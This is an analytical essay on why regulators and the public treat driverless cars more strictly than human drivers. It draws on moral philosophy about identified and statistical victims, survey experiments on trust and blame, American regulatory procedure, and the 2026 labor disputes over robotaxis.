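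The same problem affects ordinary road safety. If a city lowers a speed limit and ten fewer people die, those ten won't know they were saved, but every driver will notice the longer trip. Small and colleagues write that advocates struggle to win support for highway safety measures, and this may be part of the reason. Invisible beneficiaries could therefore help explain both strict treatment of driverless cars and weak action on road deaths. The donation experiments don't test this idea, because they compare different people a donor could help, not a visible victim with beneficiaries nobody can ever identify.

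The party responsible for a harm can be identified too. Kogut and Ritov describe earlier work in which people punished a wrongdoer more severely if the specific person had already been determined, even when they learned nothing else about that person. With a robotaxi, everyone knows the company before any crash. Feldman suspects that research on identified offenders has some of the same weaknesses as research on identified victims, so this result also needs larger tests.

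### The moral case for the known person

Even if people don't reliably favor known victims, perhaps they should. The main philosophical argument for this comes from contractualism, the view that we should act on principles that each person could reasonably accept. T. M. Scanlon developed its best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A contractualist tests a principle by comparing the strongest objection any one person has to it with the strongest objection any one person has to the alternatives. Small objections from many people do not add up, so sparing a million people a mild headache can't justify letting one person die.

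This refusal to add up claims causes a problem even when every victim is known. Hirose's *Schelling on Numbers* discusses a case in which we can rescue either one person or five others, with no other relevant difference between them. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that numbers should not decide the matter and that we should flip a coin. Most people find this hard to believe, but each of the six has an equally strong claim, so a contractualist needs to explain why we should rescue the five. Scanlon answered that the additional claims of the larger group can break the tie.

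Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) argues that we should judge the strength of a person's objection to a risk before the outcome is known, so that a small chance of death gives them a much weaker objection than certain death. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a limp. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of perfect health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying.

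About 1,000 children would die if we chose the riskier vaccine. Frick thinks we may choose it anyway, because it is the better bet for every child. Parents could reasonably choose it for one child, and making the same choice for a million children gives none of them a new reason to object. If we knew in advance which 1,000 children would die, the choice would be wrong, because each could object that we were letting them die to spare others a limp.

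This argument supports driverless cars if they lower everyone's risk. The cars would still kill some people who would have survived with human drivers, just as the riskier vaccine kills some children whom the safer one would have saved. But nobody knows beforehand who those people are, and each of them had a better chance of surviving with the cars than without them. A theory that gives special weight to known victims therefore does not extend it to the future victims of driverless cars.

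### One known victim or ten statistical ones

Suppose a miner is trapped underground and will die unless we spend all our money on a rescue. With the same money, we could remove a hazard that gives each of a million people a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. That would prevent ten expected deaths.

Frick's method compares the objections that each individual could raise. The miner can object to certain death, and nobody else can object to more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. His objection is far stronger than any other, so contractualism favors the rescue, even though nine more people will probably die than if the hazard were removed. It would still favor the rescue if the hazard threatened 100 million people and removing it would prevent 1,000 deaths, because each person's risk would be the same. But Frick does not treat contractualism as the whole of morality, and he allows that large enough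 numbers can outweigh it.

One objection is that every statistical death has a particular victim. If we rescue the miner, about ten people will die who would otherwise have lived. Each will lose as much as the miner would have, and their families will not be comforted that nobody knew their names in advance. In some cases, their identities may already be settled. For example, ten people might be living above undetected gas leaks, and only our ignorance would make their deaths look like small risks spread across a city. On this view, ten people have objections as strong as the miner's. Scanlon's tie-breaker would then favor saving the ten, while Taurek would flip a coin.

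Frick can reply that we have to justify a choice to people when we make it, with the information we have then. At that time, the miner can truthfully say that we are leaving him to near-certain death, but none of the million can. This explains why abandoning him seems worse than leaving the hazard in place, but not why the people who die later should count for less because we couldn't identify them when we made the choice.

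Timing also creates a problem for Frick's method. Suppose the miner is one of the million, and each of them was equally likely before the accident to be the one trapped. Always rescuing would then leave everyone with about a 10 in a million chance of dying, compared with about 1 in a million if the policy were always to remove the hazard. Everyone, including the miner, would have had reason to choose the second policy. Frick replies to such arguments that a policy must be justifiable to each person at every stage of carrying it out, including the moment when we leave a known man to die.

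That is a good reason for a rescue team to keep digging, but a weaker one for a regulator to spend less on prevention, because regulators mostly write rules before anyone knows who will need rescuing. If a general budget could really either prevent ten deaths or rescue one person, preventing the ten deaths is easier to defend.

A regulator deciding whether to suspend a robotaxi permit usually has no identified person to save. A suspension after a fatal crash can protect only future victims, who are as unknown as the people human drivers will kill if fewer robotaxis are on the road. The argument for giving priority to an identified person applies when a robotaxi has pinned someone underneath it or is blocking an ambulance with a patient inside, and it supports strict rules for those emergencies.

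Frick's method also gives more weight to risks that fall heavily on a few people. Ten expected deaths among a million residents mean a 1 in 100,000 risk for each resident, but ten among 1,000 road workers mean a 1 in 100 risk for each worker. If driverless cars made streets safer for most people but work zones more dangerous, the workers would have a serious objection even though nobody could say which of them would die.

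## Trust, control and blame when a machine is at fault

People may also treat driverless cars more strictly simply because a machine is driving. Researchers test this by describing the same trip or crash to two groups of people and changing only the driver. People usually demand more safety of the machine and often blame it more. But they may do so because they doubt it is as safe as a person, not because they hold it to a higher standard. When a human and a machine share the driving and both make a mistake, people often blame the human more.

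### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, estimated that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human drivers. None of the 499 people they surveyed in China suggested this figure. The researchers derived it by comparing the responses of two groups, one asked about human drivers and the other about self-driving cars.

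Each participant read a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and chose between "never accept," "hard to accept," "easy to accept" and "fully accept." The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance. The share of people who accepted a risk fell by a similar amount each time the risk grew tenfold, so the researchers could fit a line for each kind of driver and read off the risk that any given share of people would accept.

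Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020), in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, put the same questions to 549 people in South Korea. Half of those who considered human drivers would accept a yearly risk of 1.0 death per 100,000 people. For self-driving cars, half would accept only 0.22, so the cars would have to be

$$\frac{1.0}{0.22} \approx 4.5$$

times as safe. The researchers repeated this calculation at six levels of acceptance, from 30 to 80 percent, and averaged the results. They got 5.5 for South Korea and 4.7 for China. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 and 2.4.

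Participants did not accept the present risk from human drivers either. South Korea's actual death rate was 8.5 per 100,000, about eight times what half of the participants would accept from human drivers. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times the acceptable one. People who give these answers still ride in cars every day, so the surveys are better evidence of a gap between the risks people accept from human and machine drivers than of a limit anyone would enforce.

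### Trust and dread at equal safety

Liu and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine riding in a taxi. Half read that it had a human driver with an average safety record, and the others read that it was a self-driving car with the same record. In South Korea, 273 students answered similar questions, and another 120 people considered a self-driving taxi five times as safe.

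| South Korean averages (1 = very low, 10 = very high) | Human driver | Self-driving, equally safe | Self-driving, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.45 | 6.44 | 5.36 |
| Trust in the driving | 6.19 | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Acceptance of the risk | 4.57 | 4.01 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.12 | 4.64 | 5.58 |

The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups is associated with a difference in something else. Among the Chinese students, acceptance of the risk was 0.73 points lower for the self-driving car. Lower trust accounted for 0.48 points of that gap, and stronger fear accounted for none of it. The South Korean results followed the same pattern. Willingness to ride was 1.48 points lower for the equally safe self-driving taxi, but fear accounted for about three times as much of that gap as trust did.

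Dread therefore seems to discourage people from riding in driverless cars more than it makes them call the risk unacceptable. People still feared the safer driverless taxi more than the human-driven one but accepted its risk about equally, which also suggests this. A regulator deciding whether to allow the cars has to judge the risk rather than decide whether to ride in one, so dread explains strict rules less well than its effect on passengers would suggest.

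The participants were mostly students. The study didn't vary their trust or fear experimentally, so the analysis can't establish causes. The trust question is also ambiguous, because participants were asked how much they trusted the taxi's driving just after being told how safe it was. Those who gave the machine a low score may not have believed the statement, and at the time no driverless car had a long enough record to convince them.

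Anyone who thinks driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers can want stricter rules for them without applying a double standard, and many Americans do think so. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 adults in May, 65 percent said a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in, and 7 percent said a driverless one was. More people expected widespread use of driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries (34 percent) than to reduce them (21 percent). Waymo's injury record suggests that the 34 percent are mistaken, at least about Waymo, but correcting a factual mistake requires a different remedy from correcting a prejudice.

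### Overrating one's own driving

People who think they drive far better than average will see little benefit in a car that is merely safer than the average driver. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies of this with 4,566 Americans. In the first, participants estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 percent. Only 11 percent said they would ride in a driverless car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver, and those who rated their own driving more highly wanted a safer car.

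The 66 percent figure does not prove that people were boasting, because if a reckless minority causes most crashes, most drivers really are safer than average. The scale also gave people no way to say they were worse than average. The second study avoided both problems by having 896 people rank themselves among all American drivers. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76 percent of those drivers, although in a representative sample the true figure should be about 50 percent.

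Half of the participants in each study answered the safety question about a human driver for a service like Uber instead of a driverless car, and they also demanded a high level of safety. In the first study, people showed no clear preference between a human and a machine when both were 10 or 50 percent safer than the average driver. They clearly preferred the human only when both were 75 or 90 percent safer. In the second study, which used rankings, the preference appeared once the driver was safer than half of all drivers.

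In the third study, 1,925 people recruited online wanted, on average, a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of American drivers and a driverless car to be safer than 79 percent. The standard for the car was therefore 29 percentage points above the median driver. About 18 of those points applied to human drivers too, so roughly 11 were added because the driver was a machine.

In their third study, Shariff and colleagues also tried to correct people's view of their own driving. Half of the participants first read that most people wrongly believe they are better than average at many things, including driving. These participants placed their own driving at the 61st percentile, while the others placed theirs at the 73rd. Those who had read the correction also asked for less safety from human drivers, but not detectably less from driverless cars.

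Overrating one's own driving therefore helps to explain why people are choosy about drivers in general, but it may not explain why they demand so much of machines. The link in the first two studies could instead reflect a habit of picking high numbers. People answered both questions on a slider from 0 to 100, so anyone with that habit would seem both to rate their own driving highly and to demand a lot of other drivers. The 2026 YouGov survey also suggests that overrating one's own driving plays a limited part. When the question compared a driverless car with "a car driven by you," 72 percent chose the human driver, only 7 points more than when the driver was an average person.

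Concern about dangerous driving doesn't seem to increase support for AI drivers much. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, analyzed a Pew survey that asked people about dangerous driving in their own communities. People who were more concerned thought slightly better of AI drivers, other things equal, but they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, and the two effects nearly canceled out.

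### Algorithm aversion and betrayal aversion

Shariff and colleagues attribute the remaining penalty to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the effect in 2015. In one of their experiments, people could earn money for accurately forecasting how well business students would do, and had to use either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Most people who had not seen the model make forecasts chose the model, but most of those who had seen its forecasts, including some mistakes, chose their own, even though the model's mistakes were smaller.

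If people forgive machines less easily than they forgive each other, a single crash could badly damage trust in driverless cars. Polls by AAA, the American motorists' association, are consistent with this. Shariff and colleagues report that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in such a car rose from 63 percent in October 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018, soon after the death in Tempe. But the forecasting experiment doesn't explain why most people were already afraid before that crash, because its participants trusted the algorithm until they saw it fail.

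Betrayal aversion is a particularly strong reaction to harm from something meant to protect us. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003) in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2 percent chance of not working. The other had a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. Participants were willing to choose the first vaccine. If both kinds of failure are equally bad, they accepted almost twice the total risk (2 percent instead of 1.01) to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmed by the vaccine.

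Companies that advertise driverless cars as a way to save lives may provoke the same reaction when one of the cars hits somebody. Partly for this reason, Shariff and colleagues suggest that the industry's emphasis on safety could be a mistake. They did not test the idea on cars, though, and opinion in San Francisco gives some reason to doubt it. Supporters of driverless cars there gave safe driving as the top reason for their support, according to *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), a report by GrowSF, a local advocacy group friendly to the technology.

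### Control over the car

Many people dislike handing over control. Batur and Pendyala (2026) surveyed 8,567 American adults for *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* and found that 74 percent wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong. But a taxi passenger doesn't steer whether the driver is a human or a machine, so a wish to steer can't explain why participants in the taxi experiments preferred the human. Some may have valued being able to ask a driver to slow down.

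The University of Southern California's LABarometer survey (2026) allows a similar comparison in a city with robotaxis. Of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed, 27 percent felt "safe" or "very safe" from accidents in private cars, 12 percent in services like Uber and Lyft, and 9 percent in driverless services. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. People seem to lose much more confidence when they switch from their own car to a ride with a stranger than when a machine replaces that driver.

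Control does not fully explain that either, because 19 percent felt safe on the bus and 23 percent on the Metro, where passengers have no more control than in an Uber. Some people also trust the machine because it has less discretion than a person. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, roughly one in four said they would rather cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one, because they trusted its programming to stop it.

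### Opinion where robotaxis operate

The experiments by Liu, Shariff and their colleagues measured attitudes toward driverless cars when hardly anyone had used one, and most Americans still haven't. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71 percent of 5,119 adults in a February Pew Research Center survey would be uncomfortable riding in one. Among those who had ridden in one, 40 percent were very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. The ride may have reassured them, but people who were already comfortable were also more likely to take one.

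American opinion of self-driving cars has improved somewhat. AAA's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern* reports that about 60 percent of Americans were afraid of riding in one in 2025, down from 73 percent in 2018. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 25 percent of respondents were enthusiastic about the technology in September 2025. By the following May, the figure was 32 percent.

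The change in San Francisco was much larger. In September 2023, 44 percent of residents supported driverless passenger service and 51 percent opposed it, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). By July 2025, 67 percent supported it and 29 percent opposed it. GrowSF takes a side in the debate, but a later San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters also found more support than opposition. In that poll, 42 percent called self-driving cars a good thing, 18 percent reacted negatively and 39 percent had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. The poll followed the December 2025 power cut, which evidently did not turn most voters against the cars.

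These polls are evidence against a fixed aversion to machine drivers, because the aversion weakened substantially within two years in a city where people saw the cars every day. They can't separate the effect of that experience from other changes, such as the departure of Cruise.

Some of the remaining opposition has little to do with safety. In the Chronicle poll, self-described progressives were the most skeptical group, with 30 percent against the cars and 25 percent in favor. Moderates favored them by 54 percent to 10. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transportation chief, linked the progressives' view to worries about jobs. In the 2026 YouGov survey, 59 percent of people named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, and the same share named technical malfunctions.

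People can also want strict rules for driverless cars without opposing the cars. In the YouGov survey, 71 percent wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 51 percent opposed driverless taxis in their own town, so at least a fifth of respondents wanted more regulation but did not oppose the taxis.

### Who gets the blame

After a crash, the question changes from how safe a driver should be to who was at fault. Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020), three of whom also wrote *How safe is safe enough?*, studied this using imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. In most of them, the car had a main driver and a backup driver who was meant to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

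In some crashes, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup swerved into the pedestrian. People overwhelmingly blamed the backup, whether it was a human or a machine. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing. Both were at fault, but people blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in each of the first two studies.

The gap arose largely because people blamed the machine less when a human could share the blame. People gave a fully automated car, with no human driver, a blame score of 75.6 for failing to avoid the pedestrian. The machine's score was 59.5 when a human was the backup and 48.5 when a human was the main driver.

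This is evidence against a general bias against machines, but it is weaker than those numbers suggest. In the last study, which used a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, people blamed the human more, but by less than 3 points. Other studies of shared control conflict on who gets more blame. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognized that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. But the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* describes a study in which people put more blame on the automation and its manufacturer.

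Other experiments describe a crash involving a human driver and a similar one involving a machine, so participants don't have to divide blame between the two. People usually judge the machine more harshly. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, found that people blamed the driverless car more than the human driver in five of six situations.

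Judges showed the same tendency. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave 967 trial judges one of two similar cases in which a taxi hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building had fooled either the driver's eyes or the car's sensors. The materials stated that human-driven and self-driving cars had similar accident rates. In one case, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone, and the judges had to divide the fault. On average, they assigned 52 percent to the self-driving taxi and 43 percent to the human-driven one. They assigned the taxi at least half of the fault in 67 percent of the decisions about the self-driving car and 51 percent of those about the human driver. In some states, a victim who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing.

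In the other case, the taxi company had accepted liability, and the judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering. The average award was $330,000 for the self-driving taxi and $256,000 for the human-driven one, although the median was $100,000 for both. The same company would have paid either way, so a dislike of corporations can't easily explain the difference.

The bias in the fault case was real but not enormous. Judges who read a version that named the human driver assigned an average of 39 percent of the fault to "Brad," 43 percent to "DeShawn" and 47 percent to "Bonnie." These averages did not differ significantly from one another, but Bonnie's also did not differ significantly from the machine's.

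The experiments suggest that how much people blame a machine depends on who else they can blame. This could help explain why regulators and prosecutors respond differently to robotaxis and driver assistance. When a Tesla with Full Self-Driving switched on killed the man on Interstate 80, authorities could investigate the person behind the wheel. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the nearest human a "moral crumple zone," because that person absorbs the blame for a system they only partly control. Awad and Levine's team worried that this tendency to blame the human would make juries too lenient with the makers of these systems, whereas people usually fear that juries will be too harsh.

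When a robotaxi crashes, there are fewer parties to blame. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants put little blame on the users of fully autonomous cars but a great deal on manufacturers and the government. They blamed the government more when the crash was severe. Officials who expect the public to blame them for a robotaxi's crash, but not for an ordinary driver's, have a reason to be stricter with robotaxis even if they trust the technology.

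People may also blame the software itself, although the law does not allow it to be held at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused harm, such as a scam that used a cloned voice. Of these, 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases where people had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of its share moved to the user or the victim rather than to the companies that had deployed the system. A robotaxi passenger is not a user in this sense, so if jurors divided fault the same way in a robotaxi case, some of the machine's share could fall on an injured pedestrian.

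## Legal and political reasons that need no bias

Law and politics could produce this unequal treatment even if everyone judged risks correctly. American law often requires the maker of a new product to prove that it is safe, but requires the government to prove that an old one is dangerous. Officials can also control one company more easily than millions of drivers. The people who would gain from a safer technology rarely organize to support it. There is strong evidence that the law favors old hazards even when nobody dreads the new ones, but dread may still add to the effect.

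### Screening new hazards, setting standards for old ones

*Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) divides American safety regulation into two procedures. Under screening, a company needs permission before it sells a product or opens a plant. Standard setting lets people act as they choose until an agency writes a rule requiring them to act more safely. Congress mostly chose screening for new hazards and standard setting for old ones.

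| | Screening | Standard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The company applies | The agency proposes a rule |
| Who must prove what | The company: that the product is safe enough | The agency: that the risk is significant |
| Who pays for the research | The company | The agency |
| What delay does | Keeps the product off the market | Lets the hazard continue |
| Whether cost limits the rule | Rarely | Usually |

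Two Supreme Court cases show how the law protects old hazards from stricter regulation. In 1980, the court threw out a workplace limit on benzene, which causes leukemia, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had not shown that existing exposures posed a significant risk. In 1981, the court upheld a limit on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease. OSHA estimated that 15 percent of textile workers would still get the disease under that limit, but it could not legally set a stricter one because the industry could not afford it.

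The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needs much less evidence to refuse a new food additive, because it can do so simply on the ground that the manufacturer has not proved the additive safe. Natural foods don't need this approval, and neither do substances that scientists already regarded as safe when the FDA asked them in the late 1950s. New drugs also need approval. The Clean Air Act similarly requires permits for major new sources of pollution but mostly applies general standards to old ones.

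The cost of proving that a product is safe can keep a safe product off the market. If testing a pesticide costs $20 million and the maker expects to earn only $19 million from it, the maker won't apply for approval, and farmers will go on using older pesticides.

Huber thought that this often left people with the more dangerous product. The FDA banned soda bottles made of acrylonitrile plastic because traces of acrylonitrile, a carcinogen, leached into the drink. Glass bottles sometimes exploded, and by his account they had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year before plastic ones arrived. The agency had no legal power to consider which kind of bottle was more dangerous. But Huber did not estimate how many cancers the plastic would have caused, and other plastics later replaced most of the glass anyway.

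His example of artificial sweeteners has held up less well. Congress passed a special act to keep saccharin legal, even though the sweetener seemed to carry some cancer risk. Aspartame, a newer sweetener, reached the market only after a ten-year delay, and the FDA could not approve it merely for being safer than saccharin. Later research suggested that the cancers saccharin caused in rats had little relevance to people, and in 2000 the government removed it from its list of suspected carcinogens. The delay in approving aspartame may therefore not have left consumers with a worse product.

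Huber also claimed that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace. This goes too far, since asbestos insulation and leaded gasoline were once new. Gillette and Krier (1990), in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, call his outlook technological optimism and point out that people may care about more than the number of deaths and injuries. They also doubt that expert agencies would weigh risks as well as he expected. These objections concern how good new technology is and who should regulate it, so his description of the two procedures could be right even if the objections are correct.

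### Deaths from approval and deaths from delay

Huber thought Congress treated new hazards more strictly because legislators saw almost no downside to blocking a new product. Cleaning up an old factory costs its owner money, and banning a familiar product annoys its customers, but people who never get a new product don't know what they are missing. He thought legislators were wrong about the economic costs but fairly accurate about the political consequences. He was skeptical that fear of rare catastrophes explained the stricter treatment, because old technologies cause catastrophes too.

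Officials who approve products face similar incentives. In 1960, an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, which was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer reviewing the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety. By the time the company withdrew it in 1962, doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug eventually harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and Congress passed a law requiring stronger proof before approval.

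Frances Kelsey was right to block thalidomide, but an official who delays a good drug faces much less criticism than one who approves a drug like thalidomide. In April 1981, a large Norwegian trial reported that timolol, a beta blocker, cut deaths among heart attack survivors by more than a third. The FDA approved timolol for that use in November and said it might save 7,000 or more lives a year. At that rate, about 4,000 people could have died because of the seven-month wait. The true number was probably lower, because doctors take time to adopt a drug and could already prescribe a similar one. Still, no family could know that timolol would have saved their relative, and nobody held hearings about the delay.

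The incentive changes when people know what they are waiting for. In October 1988, more than 1,000 AIDS activists protested at FDA headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency had already been preparing quicker procedures for life-threatening diseases, and it introduced them that month. The people whom driverless cars would save can't organize this way, because none of them knows they are in that group.

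This explanation holds even if officials judge every risk correctly, but it still depends partly on voters' psychology. If voters counted the deaths they couldn't see, they would also blame officials for delay.

### One fleet and millions of drivers

California's DMV needed only one order to take Waymo off the state's freeways. The state has more than 27 million licensed drivers, and it can generally suspend their licenses only one at a time, after each driver has done something wrong.

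Such an order may be convenient, but it would not achieve much. *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Waymo has about 4,000 driverless cars, compared with 298 million registered vehicles in the United States. Even a complete halt would affect only about one vehicle in 75,000.

Governments can also reach human drivers through carmakers. In the early 1970s, NHTSA adopted a rule under which most 1974 cars would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. This single order affected millions of drivers, but they hated it, and so many of them were voters that Congress banned the requirement in October 1974. Gillette and Krier note that people who objected to mandatory seat belts in their cars still buckled up when told to on a plane.

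Nearly nine in ten Americans old enough to drive have a license, so strict rules for human drivers inconvenience most of the electorate. Strict robotaxi rules inconvenience few voters so far, because only 5 percent of Americans in the February 2026 Pew survey had ever ridden in a driverless car.

The safety gain for each voter is also small at first. Suppose robotaxis replaced 1 percent of a city's driving and killed 80 percent fewer people per mile. An average American has about an 11.5 in 100,000 chance of dying on the road each year. Using the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, each resident's gain would be worth

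$$\frac{11.5}{100{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.8 \times \$14.2 \text{ million} \approx \$13 \text{ a year}$$

Few people would go to a council meeting over a safety gain worth $13 a year to them, but a taxi driver who stood to lose $30,000 a year probably would. In a city of a million people, the safety gains would total about $13 million a year, roughly what 440 such drivers would lose. The drivers therefore have a serious complaint, although the calculation excludes cheaper or better rides and whatever the drivers earn in other jobs.

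### The 2026 disputes over driving jobs

In September 2026, four members of the Minneapolis City Council proposed that every driverless car carry a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, who could take over the controls. Rogelberg reports that council members cited safety, traffic disruption and the loss of work for thousands of gig drivers. Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban." The council passed it on October 1, but *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (Longworth, 2026) reports that Mayor Jacob Frey decided to veto it. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reports that an override failed on a 7–5 vote. Supporters of the rules said they would try again.

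Drivers had more success in Massachusetts. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, reports that after pressure from labor groups, the governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalized driverless ride services. The groups included the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. Mark Fagan, a transportation consultant who teaches at Harvard, called unions "a pretty substantial voting bloc."

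In New York, State Senator Luis Sepulveda wants to require a human driver in every vehicle for hire. He told the commentator John Stossel, who wrote about the exchange for Reason, that he couldn't support something that would put more than 100,000 people out of work "almost overnight," and that Waymo should pay for the disruption. Stossel replied that a ban would lead to deaths, and that most of the typists and elevator operators whom machines replaced found other work.

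The two sides also disagree about safety. Sepulveda doubts that human drivers are less safe than driverless cars, and unions argue that the cars can't cope with severe weather or road hazards. Injury data from the cities where Waymo now operates support Stossel, but they provide little evidence about how safe the cars would be in a Minnesota winter.

There is less evidence about jobs. A drivers' union in Atlanta says Waymo is already lowering its members' pay (Landymore 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). But robotaxis still provide less than 0.5 percent of Uber's trips, so most of the job losses people are arguing about have not happened yet.

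Uber has its own reasons to side with the unions, according to *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Waymo runs its own booking app in several cities and could cut Uber out of rides. Uber wants lawmakers to require robotaxi operators to use human drivers too, and in New Jersey its lobbyists proposed that people drive at least 85 percent of rides during a three-year pilot. Waymo says such rules are unnecessary because it already competes alongside human drivers. Uber is unlikely to be acting out of fear of the technology, since it has put more than $10 billion into vehicles and stakes in self-driving companies.

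Manny Pastreich, who leads a service workers' union in New York, said that pressure from Uber and labor had helped delay the next stages of the rollout. Economic interests can evidently slow driverless cars even if people don't dread them. But Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, is also rich and well organized, and we can't predict which side will win from the interests involved. California based its freeway order on repeated driving errors, not jobs, so labor politics explains delays in opening new markets better than it explains that order.

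### The cost of saving a year of life

If procedure and politics shape rules more than the number of deaths does, the cost of saving a life should vary widely from one rule to another. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States and calculated the net cost of each per year of life saved.

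| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |

Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median toxin control cost 58 times as much per year of life saved as the median measure against injuries.

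Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that many of the measures were never put into effect, so much of the money that regulators seem to have wasted on toxins was never spent. Nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls that no agency had ever adopted. No agency had even proposed the most expensive one, which would have controlled chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. The list also counted some measures twice. Arsenic controls at glass plants appeared once at $2.3 million and again at $51 million because two analysts had disagreed about the cost.

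In a later paper, Tengs and John Graham claimed that the country could save 60,200 more lives a year by moving money from expensive measures to cheap ones. Heinzerling objected that the EPA had carried out only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in that paper, so the money for the rest had never been spent and could not be moved. Tengs replied that the research was not meant to assess the regulatory system, and that some controls could be partly in use without a rule. Heinzerling thought it unlikely that companies would voluntarily adopt such expensive controls.

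She also criticized the choice to count only deaths, which leaves out nonfatal illness and damage to nature, and to discount future years of life by 5 percent a year. Discounting makes cancer prevention look worse because cancer can take decades to develop. If a control prevents deaths 30 years later, discounting multiplies its cost per year of life by

$$1.05^{30} \approx 4.3$$

That is a large distortion, but it can't explain a 58-fold gap alone.

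The spread in the data is real, but it reflects what analysts studied more than what regulators did. The EPA rejected many expensive controls, which suggests that it took cost seriously. The data also don't fit the division between old and new hazards very well, since arsenic and asbestos were not new.

The Life You Can Save's *How Much Are We Willing to Spend to Save a Life* summarizes a newer comparison, the economist John Morrall's 2003 list of 76 federal regulations. The cost per life saved ranged from about $100,000, for rules such as one on childproof lighters, to over $1 billion for a limit on formaldehyde at work. But *Three Myths about Federal Regulation* finds that published rules rarely include numerical estimates of costs or benefits, so any such list covers an unusual minority of them.

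### Old and new coal plants

Nuclear power and driverless cars were both new and frightening when regulators acted, so they do little to separate the legal explanation from the psychological ones. A better test is whether the law also favors old hazards over new ones that nobody dreads.

People have no reason to dread a new coal boiler at a power plant more than an old one, and the new one usually pollutes less. Yet the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act made owners of large new boilers remove up to 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, a gas that damages the lungs, from their emissions. In practice, they had to install a scrubber, which could cost $25 million to $150 million for a fairly small boiler. Existing boilers were exempt from this federal requirement unless their owners made major changes to them.

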